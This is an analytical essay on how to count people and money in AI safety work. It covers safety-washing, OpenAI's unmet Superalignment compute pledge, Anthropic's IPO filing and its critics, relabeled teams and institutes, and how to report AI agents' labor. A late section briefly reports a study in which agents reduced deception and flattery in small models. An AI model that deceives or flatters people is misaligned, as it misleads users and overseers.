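Mixed budgets are a particular problem in AI because people who build more powerful systems and people who try to make them safe often work side by side. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Machine Alignment Monday 8/8/22* (2022) compares this to an imaginary "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Greenpeace go to the same parties.

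### Scholl's and Vaintrob's accounts

Adam Scholl's 2022 essay *Safetywashing*, published two years before the benchmark study of the same name, modeled the term on greenwashing. Its example was Chevron, which spent little on a two-acre butterfly preserve in California and many millions on advertisements about it. Scholl thought greenwashing often does some good and that some of the people involved are sincere. But Scholl expected that as alignment attracted more money and talent, more people would have a reason to make their projects look helpful to it.

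Scholl thought safety-washing had already begun. One new company was training AI models to operate every kind of software and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed, based only on the company's website, that the project did more harm than good. The term "safety-washing" may be older, since one reader remembered hearing it often in AI ethics circles in 2018.

In January 2023, Lizka Vaintrob defined safety-washing as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that safety is a high priority for a company, when it isn't. A company might choose whichever safety problem is most convenient, or say "safety" when it means that a model is unbiased and not hateful. It might also publicize a safety team that has little power. Vaintrob worried that these tactics give people a false sense of security and weaken companies' incentive to reduce the danger.

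A safety team may do safety research full-time at a company that never acts on its findings. A headcount should still include its members.

One of Vaintrob's readers objected that outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so people could use the accusation of safety-washing to attack anyone with a different opinion. The reader gave the example of a researcher who finds the arguments for existential risk flimsy and works on harm from current systems instead. Vaintrob called this a good point. The researcher's work counts as AI safety under the broad definition but not the narrow one, and either way the researcher isn't misleading anyone.

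People can also mislead themselves. One of Scholl's readers left a well-paid job for a traineeship in AI policy at the European Parliament, and later decided that they had been aiming to do something that looked like a contribution to AI safety. This person would probably belong in a count based on intent, but perhaps not in one based on results.

Scholl's readers disagreed about whether X-Risk Sheets would help. Hendrycks recommended the sheets, on which researchers explain how their paper reduces existential risk. A critic expected researchers to treat them as a formality, and feared that people with nothing to say about safety would feel pressured to claim some relevance. The critic had spent about two years on a platform for forecasting AI, decided that it hadn't mattered much for alignment, and thought researchers could make a similar case on the sheets for almost any AI paper.

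A colleague of Hendrycks replied that a written argument is at least specific enough for others to criticize, and suggested requiring the sheets only for papers that claim to be about safety or seek safety funding. That seems right as long as somebody reads the sheets. An estimator who only counted completed sheets would reward the behavior the critic feared.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

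In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company dedicated 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this effort. The team took in OpenAI's previous alignment researchers and some staff from elsewhere in the company, so anyone who counted the whole team as new to the field would have counted some people twice.

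The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Jeremy Kahn then reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never came close to providing the 20%. Their account fits what Leike said publicly.

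Kahn also found that nobody had made clear how to calculate the 20%. OpenAI could have supplied a steady amount each year or left most of it until the end. The pledge was also easy to misread, because the 20% applied only to computing power already secured when the pledge was made. If a company makes such a pledge with 100 units secured, then uses 1,000 units over the next four years, it has promised 20 units, or 2% of what it uses. A reader who remembered the pledge as "20% of its computing power" would expect 200.

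Later in 2024, OpenAI told US senators that the commitment had always covered safety work across the whole company, not just one team. But the announcement had tied the computing power to superintelligent systems, and "safety work" can include much more than that. OpenAI's 2026 monitoring of its models, for example, adds about 20% in computing overhead. If that applied to everything the company ran, monitoring would take up

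20 / (100 + 20) ≈ 17% of its computing power

If safety work is defined loosely enough, a company could nearly keep a 20% computing pledge through monitoring alone, without giving its alignment researchers any computing power. This is only an illustration, since outsiders can't tell how OpenAI uses its computers without its internal records.

### What the companies' figures can show

A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its business in a legal filing, and investors can sue if the filing misleads them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, is therefore a better source than a blog post, though it carries the standard notice that the US securities regulator has not judged its accuracy.

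Anthropic describes its legal form, a public benefit corporation, as consistent with its commitment to AI safety and responsibility. A trust whose members have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise generally elects most of its board. These facts are easy to check, but they concern the company's purpose and who controls it, not how its employees spend their time.

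*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) puts Anthropic's workforce at more than 5,000. If an estimator classified staff by the company's stated purpose, all of them would count as safety workers, more than four times McAleese's total for the entire field. Arb Research found in 2025 that safety teams made up less than 5% of staff. If that still holds, Anthropic's safety teams have fewer than about 250 people.

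The same choice affects spending estimates even more. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's amended filing lists $895.4 billion in commitments to buy computing power. An estimator would add about $9 billion to the total for each 1% of that sum counted as safety spending, though presumably over many years.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, found that the original filing put little emphasis on catastrophe. He thought it mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which is a reason to leave the trustees out of a narrow count.

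Companies can have reasons to avoid the safety label as well as to seek it. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its position on safety could bring political backlash and disproportionate regulation. A company with that worry might describe its safety work as "reliability" or "security".

The Future of Life Institute's latest index, which ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, is an outside assessment of what companies do, but it doesn't measure how many people do that work. A company could probably improve its ranking by publishing more about work it already does.

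| Claim | Source | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of computing power secured by July 2023 | OpenAI | Almost nothing without internal records |
| About 40,000 people working on "safety and security" | Meta | Some of the content reviewers, but not the rest |
| About 200 full-time safety staff at OpenAI | Olson | Some of them, from public profiles and papers |
| A legal purpose of developing AI responsibly | Anthropic | The legal documents, but not staff time |
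| First place for risk assessment | Future of Life Institute | Published evaluations, but not staff or spending |

### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse Anthropic of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while racing to build AI that improves itself. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The organizer was the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit unrelated to the Stanford center of the same name.

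The Center for AI Safety presents its statement *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) as a challenge to the gap between Anthropic's public image and its conduct. Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) lists three charges: that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but pitches it to investors as an advantage, that in February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* makes similar claims about Anthropic's lobbying on California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act.

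It is debatable how firmly Anthropic ever promised to pause training. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic originally wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly" required it to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. One critic recalls employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast. People inside and outside the company may have believed the promise was stronger than the written policy.

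An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company has tried to create a "race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer can succeed commercially and by getting companies to compete on safety. The spokesperson said Anthropic remained true to its vision, defending its general approach but not answering each charge. Mowshowitz summarizes the company's position on pausing as the view that most measures to slow down AI would be useless unless the whole industry adopted them.

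In *AISN #86*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatories by November 24. They include Stephen Casper, a lead author of the Singapore research priorities; Émile Torres, a critic of the AI safety movement; and Guillaume Verdon, who wants faster AI development. People with such different views are unlikely to share a definition of AI safety, so their signatures are weak evidence of where its boundary should be.

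The charges also have little bearing on a headcount of safety researchers, because a company can be dangerous and still employ them. Even if every charge is correct, an Anthropic employee who works on interpretability still belongs in the count. The charges matter more to an estimator who counts the whole company because of its mission, or who subtracts the harm a company does from the value of its safety work.

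### The White House accord

Six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, names SpaceX in place of xAI, and gives the deadlines that followed in December:

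| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no set date for finishing. But according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are supposed to monitor models' alignment in critical areas and keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Someone who builds such a monitor does safety work under either definition.

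The deadlines set no minimum team size and don't require new staff, so a company could comply by giving a team name to people who already do the job. If each of the six companies formed a team of 20 from existing staff, a count based on team membership would rise by 120 people, more than a tenth of McAleese's total, even though nobody was doing more safety work. The effect could be largest at a company like Meta, which has described safety as part of its ordinary research and so may have many people it could relabel. The companies may also hire, and nobody can yet know the mix of new and relabeled staff.

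A budget total that adds companies' safety spending to auditors' revenue counts audit fees twice. If a company pays an auditor $5 million, that money appears in both figures.

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes a standards body, without government oversight, that the three companies hope to launch by early 2027. If its staff come from the companies' existing safety teams, it will add to the count of safety organizations but not to the number of people in the field.

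One of Vaintrob's readers, who had studied the Fair Trade movement, said that big companies' involvement seemed to weaken its existing standards and produce many certificates with low requirements. The reader considered this only weak evidence about AI, where companies hold much of the knowledge a standard would need.

### Work that loses the safety name

Governments have also dropped the word "safety" from the names of institutes whose work largely continues. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June, the US renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026, a presidential order directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

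Some of the work changed along with the names. The British government said its institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. That might justify removing a few people from a broad count, but not from a narrow one that excludes those topics. The Center for AI Safety reported in August 2026 that the institute was still comparing the hacking abilities of open and closed models.

The American center also continued to test models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the center's plans to evaluate models before their release. The center had made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, when it was still a "safety" institute, and the parties had since renegotiated them.

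The table shows how each change could distort a keyword count. These effects are inferences from how such searches work, not measurements.

| Change | Work a search could miss | Work a search could wrongly add |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute | The institute's later output, in a search for "safety" | Ordinary cybersecurity, in a search widened to "AI security" |
| US AI Safety Institute to CAISI | The center's later output, in a search for "safety" | Routine technical standards, in a search widened to "AI standards" |
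| "Artificial intelligence" to "Super Intelligence" | Federal safety work, in a search for "AI safety" | Federal documents on everyday AI, in a search for "superintelligence" |

The change to "Super Intelligence" could be the most confusing. AI safety researchers have long used "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so the word is a useful sign that a document is about existential risk. A simple search for such documents would now also return a federal notice about a "Super Intelligence" chatbot that answers tax questions.

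McAleese's lists include 75 FTEs at the British institute, about 7% of his total. An estimator who searched for organizations with "safety" in their names would have found the institute in 2024 and missed it in 2025, although most of its staff were doing the same work.

### How to detect relabeling

The change in a total based on labels has three parts:

change in labeled work = new work + existing work that gains the label − work that loses it

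Suppose a field grows from 100 labeled FTEs to 150 by adding 20 new FTEs, gaining 40 from renamed teams and losing 10 that no longer carry the label. The labeled total has risen by half, but only 20 FTEs of work are new.

The simplest safeguard is to apply one definition to every year, which means recounting earlier years whenever the list of keywords or organizations changes. The recent conference counts used one definition for papers from every year, so a shifting definition can't explain the growth in safety's share that they show. But authors may have changed how they describe their work, and that could affect counts made by software that reads only titles and abstracts.

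Checking the content of the work can catch some relabeling. One way is to classify each paper twice, first from its full abstract and then from the abstract with safety vocabulary and any statement of motive removed. If 100 papers qualify the first time and only 70 of them qualify the second, a person should read the other 30 to see what the researchers did. Some of the 30 will be real safety papers, because the deleted words also carry information about the research. For a renamed company team, the equivalent is to compare its job descriptions, papers and tools from before and after the change.

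The most informative method is to follow the same people over time. A company might announce a safety team of 40, of whom 25 moved from another team and kept their old tasks, 5 moved and took on new safety tasks, and 10 came from outside. If the 25 weren't doing safety work before, the company has added 15 FTEs of safety work, not 40. If 4 of the 10 outsiders came from AI safety nonprofits that didn't replace them, the field has gained only 11.

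Outsiders can do part of this with staff pages, professional profiles and author lists. But job titles are labels too, and many company employees publish nothing. The company could do it easily, since it knows who moved and what they worked on before. The accord's auditors will be inside the companies, but they are assigned to monitor models, not to check staff numbers.

Nobody has measured the total effect of relabeling and safety-washing on the size of the field. Ren and colleagues tested benchmarks, and their results can't be converted into people or dollars. The individual cases at OpenAI and Anthropic don't show how common such cases are. In some years, it's unclear even whether the net effect was to make the field look larger or smaller. In 2025, for example, companies may have been renaming ordinary work as safety while two governments were removing the word from their institutes'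 names.

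## How the definition changes the total

Published figures range from about 600 people to tens of thousands as the definition widens, but they come from different years and are in different units. The table lists six groups, from the narrowest definition to the broadest. McAleese estimated the first two and Hilton the third. The two author counts are from Roytburg and Miller, and the last figure is from Meta.

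| Group | Figure | Period | Unit | Who counts | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical work on existential risk | 604 | 2025 | FTEs | Staff at technical safety organizations | Some may work on lesser risks |
| Governance and advocacy | 500 | 2025 | FTEs | Staff at non-technical safety organizations | Can be added to the 604 |
| Complementary roles | 770 | 2022 | FTEs | Support staff, inferred from staff ratios | The 604 and 500 include some of them |
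| Researchers whose work is relevant by content | 9,634 | 2020–2025 | Authors | Authors whose papers match only safety keywords | Includes some of the 604 |
| Responsible AI | 11,056 | 2020–2025 | Authors | Authors whose papers match any ethics keyword | Can be added to the 9,634, but leaves out compliance staff |
| Trust and safety | About 40,000 | First half of 2025 | People | Everyone at Meta working on "safety and security" | One company, and mostly not harm from AI |

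Only two pairs of these figures can safely be added: 604 + 500 = 1,104 FTEs, and 9,634 + 11,056 = 20,690 authors. All six figures add up to 62,564, but that isn't the size of any real group because it mixes FTEs with people and 2022 figures with 2025 figures, and double-counts any Google DeepMind researcher who publishes safety papers.

Counting authors is also a poor way to count academics, since many authors work at companies. Hilton's estimates give a rough idea of the academic contribution in 2022, because the one method with an explicit allowance for academics gave a total about 330 FTEs higher than the other two. A rule based on the content of the work would add more than Hilton's narrow rule.

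### How much each step matters

| Change | Before | After | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add governance and advocacy | 604 FTEs | 1,104 FTEs | 1.8 |
| Add complementary roles to Hilton's estimate | 400 FTEs | 1,170 FTEs | 2.9 |
| Add responsible-AI authors to safety authors | 9,634 authors | 20,690 authors | 2.1 |
| Count authors of safety papers instead of technical FTEs | 604 FTEs | 9,634 authors | 16 |
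| Add everyone in Meta's "safety and security" figure | 1,104 FTEs | About 41,100 | 37 |

Adding governance, support staff or ethics researchers multiplies the total by about two or three. The multiplier for support staff is the least certain, since Hilton's interval for it runs from 1 to almost 7.

Trust and safety is the only new kind of work that could make the total more than ten times larger, and whether it does depends on how much of that work concerns harm from AI systems. If Meta's 40,000 trust and safety workers are all full-time and spend a quarter of their time on such harm, they add 10,000 FTEs and the total rises about tenfold. If they spend 2% of their time on it, they add 800 FTEs and the total less than doubles.

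### Why there are 16 authors for every FTE

Roytburg and Miller count 9,634 people who wrote purely safety papers, about 16 times McAleese's 604 technical FTEs. Most of the gap probably arises because the two counts cover different time spans and use different units (authors and FTEs), so the ratio doesn't show that McAleese missed 15 out of every 16 people in the field.

McAleese estimated how much work people were doing in 2025, whereas the author count covers six years of conferences. Of the 9,634 authors, 8,401 have only one paper in the data, so each of them appears in only one year. The other 1,233 have at least two papers and appear in anywhere from one to six years. The number of authors active in an average year must therefore lie between these two figures:

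(8,401 + 1,233) / 6 ≈ 1,606

(8,401 + 6 × 1,233) / 6 ≈ 2,633

Counting a single year reduces the ratio from 16 to between 2.7 and 4.4. The number for 2025 may exceed the average because the field has grown, though Roytburg and Miller's data don't include that year's NeurIPS and ICML papers.

Counting authors rather than FTEs could explain the rest of the difference. If an active author spends a quarter of the year on safety research, 1,606 to 2,633 authors make about 400 to 660 FTEs, a range that includes McAleese's 604. The quarter is a guess, but it seems plausible for people who mostly write one safety paper and move on.

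The two totals could match even if they contained mostly different people. The overlap is probably small, since only about a sixth of the conference tracker's 2026 safety papers had a visible link to a known safety organization.

To isolate the effect of the definition, an estimator has to hold the unit and the period constant. Roytburg and Miller's data make this possible:

| | Safety only | Safety and mixed | Safety, mixed and ethics |
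|---|---|---|---|
| Authors with at least one paper | 9,634 | 13,426 | 20,690 |
| Authors with at least two papers | 1,233 | 3,561 | 4,564 |

Widening the definition from safety only to safety and ethics multiplies the count by 2.1 in the top row and 3.7 in the bottom row. Requiring authors to have a second paper divides the count by 3.8 to 7.8, depending on the column, so the threshold for counting an author affects the count more here than the definition does.

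The 1,233 are about twice McAleese's 604, but as a count of committed safety researchers they leave out some of the most productive ones, because they exclude "mixed" authors. An author with ten safety papers becomes mixed if even one of them matches an ethics keyword. Only 9% of authors with one paper are mixed, compared with 51% of those with more. The larger count of 3,561 includes people who work mostly on ethics.

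### The same steps in dollars

The most recent list of narrow spending is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, an online platform for funding projects. The November 2026 edition's figures for 13 funders total about $566 million given in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for $409 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total.

Manifund warns that some money appears in more than one row. For example, Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, which makes its own grants. This double counting adds little to the total. BlueDot, Manifund and Lightcone Commons, a new joint grantmaking program, all pass on money from other donors, but their 2026 rows add up to only $64 million.

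The 2026 total depends on the definition of AI safety work. It includes $100 million from Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, but that is its planned giving in all areas, including animal welfare. It also includes an estimated $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation for "AI resilience", which covers biosecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of models. Leaving out both amounts would reduce the total to about $1.5 billion.

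Even a single funder's total depends on what is counted. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million for technical safety, security and field-building in 2025. Manifund's total for Coefficient is $409 million, based on public lists of grants by two of its funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks more generally.

*AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026), a model of future donations, uses a much lower figure of $220 million as its 2025 baseline for "strict" AI safety. Coefficient Giving says it alone committed more than that. The post doesn't explain which grants count as strict, so the gap could reflect a narrower definition or missing data.

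Multi-year commitments can also be mistaken for annual spending. Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years and $68 million for the research group Epoch AI over three. Counting both in full in 2026 adds more than $138 million to that year's total, while spreading them evenly adds about $58 million. Fortune (2025) reported an estimate by the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt that a few donors had together put more than $1 billion into efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI. That sum is cumulative, so it isn't comparable to Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026.

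Grant lists leave out political spending, although Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, shows that it has become a category of its own. They also leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety research, which could be as large as all the philanthropy. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives that share for one week. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at close to $40 billion a year. If half of that went to research, and if the 6% held all year, safety would get

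$40 billion × 0.5 × 0.06 = $1.2 billion

The half is an assumption, and a quarter would give $600 million.

| Spending | Amount | Period | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Strict" AI safety philanthropy | $220 million | 2025 | Unclear rule |
| Giving on Manifund's list | $566 million | 2025 | Some grants are not public |
| Expected giving on Manifund's list | $1.85 billion | 2026 | Mixes plans, commitments and estimates |
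| Anthropic's safety computing | $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion | 2026 | Depends on an assumed research share |
| Responsible AI at 100 very large companies | At least $1.575 billion | Annual plans | Survey answers, not accounts |
| Trust and safety | No total | – | Probably billions at Meta alone |

Manifund's total of $566 million is 2.6 times the strict 2025 figure. Adding the responsible-AI budgets of just 100 very large companies nearly quadruples Manifund's total. Including trust and safety could plausibly push the total past ten times the philanthropic figure, but nobody has published the budgets needed to check.

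### Ratios of safety to capability work

People often compare the number working on safety with the number making AI more capable. Such a ratio depends on the definition of safety as much as a total does. Dividing CSET's count of about 519,000 AI developers in the United States by two of the safety counts gives

519,000 / 604 ≈ 859 developers for each technical safety FTE

519,000 / 20,690 ≈ 25 developers for each safety or ethics author

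Safety work looks 34 times scarcer in the first result than in the second, although both use the same number of developers. Neither result is a sound estimate, because CSET's figure covers one country while the safety counts cover the world. Many of the 519,000 also build things like fraud detectors, and some of them presumably work on safety.

The choice of developers matters too. Olson's count at four leading AI companies gives about 28 other employees for each full-time safety worker. This is close to the 25 above only by coincidence, because the 28 include salespeople and the safety staff are a much smaller group than the 20,690 authors.

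### Counting work done by AI

All the headcounts so far measure human work, but AI agents now do some alignment research too. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes using agents to reduce ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception and flattery. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and got a score. The agents could build on one another's results.

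The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. The faults also had ready-made benchmarks, which many alignment problems lack.

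It isn't clear how to count the agents' work, because hours, cost and results give different totals. The agents could have worked for up to 5 × 48 × 10 = 2,400 hours, or 1.2 FTEs for a year if an FTE is 2,000 hours. At about $4 an hour for running the AI model, those hours cost $9,600, which would pay for only 64 hours of a human researcher at the study's rate of $150 an hour, or about 0.03 FTEs. Measured by results on these particular tasks, the work might be worth several people.

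The amounts involved are already large enough to swamp a headcount. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives a ratio of 19 to 1 for the research organization. McAleese listed 40 safety FTEs at Anthropic. If they used agents at the research organization's rate, the agents' hours would equal

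40 × 19 = 760 FTEs

That is more than McAleese's total for technical safety work worldwide. But an hour of an agent's time isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's. According to the Korean summary, about 80% of the time in interactive sessions was spent waiting for a person to respond, so running more agents doesn't increase output proportionally.

Agents are also less independent than people. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that their errors are more strongly correlated because they share weights, training processes and data. A standard formula shows what this does to their value as checks on one another. If n judgments have an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces random error only as much as this number of independent judgments would:

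n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With 100 agents and a hypothetical correlation of 0.2, the result is about 4.8. The formula is less relevant when agents run different experiments, since 100 experiments can produce 100 useful results.

Computing power limits what any of this labor can achieve. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model of AI research in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing^0.45. In this model, doubling labor without adding computing power would raise progress by only about 46%, whether the labor is human or AI. The model covers AI research in general, so the exponents for safety research may differ.

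A reader of Redwood Research's blog also criticized the "fraction of work done by AIs" as a measure, because companies do different work when they have AI. A team that once tested five ideas may have agents test 150, most of which it would never have paid people to test.

The safest approach is to count only people in FTEs and report AI labor separately, in agent hours, cost and computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI systems and how companies allocate computing power. If companies reported both measures separately for safety research, estimators could see how much work the headcounts leave out.

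### A standard for reporting the size of the field

An estimator should publish the inclusion rule next to the number, with the date, the unit and a few borderline cases. Otherwise the figure's meaning can change when others repeat it. Longterm Wiki's *Safety Spending at Scale* said about 2,000 to 3,500 people worked full-time on AI safety research. An automated check on the same site rated the claim only partly supported, because the source referred to a few thousand people working on major AI risks, not all of them focused on power-seeking AI.

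Estimators should also give nested totals instead of a single figure, starting with the narrowest group and adding one kind of work at a time, all in the same unit and year. A funder interested in existential risk can then use the first total, and a regulator interested in all harm can use a broader one.

The estimator should publish the list behind the total, with each organization's staff and the share counted as safety. Readers could correct McAleese's entries only because he had published them. Some staff may not want their names published, but a list of organizations is enough to reveal most duplicates and omissions. The estimator should also mark any people or money that could appear in two rows, as Manifund does in its funding table.

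Finally, each total needs its own range. Hilton's single interval combined uncertainty about the data with uncertainty about whom to count, so readers can't tell how much it would narrow with better data. With nested totals, the differences between totals show the effect of the definition, and each range can show the uncertainty in staff numbers and shares.

For the invented company with 100 employees, such a report might look like this. The narrow ranges count 0% to 60% of the work of the engineers who train the model on human ratings. The broad range counts 20% to 80% of the work of both these engineers and those who make the product robust.

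| Total | FTEs | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Direct work on catastrophic harm | 8 | 6 to 12 |
| The same, plus 3 support staff | 11 | 9 to 15 |
| Direct work on any harm, plus the same support staff | 35 | 30 to 40 |
| AI agents | Reported separately | – |
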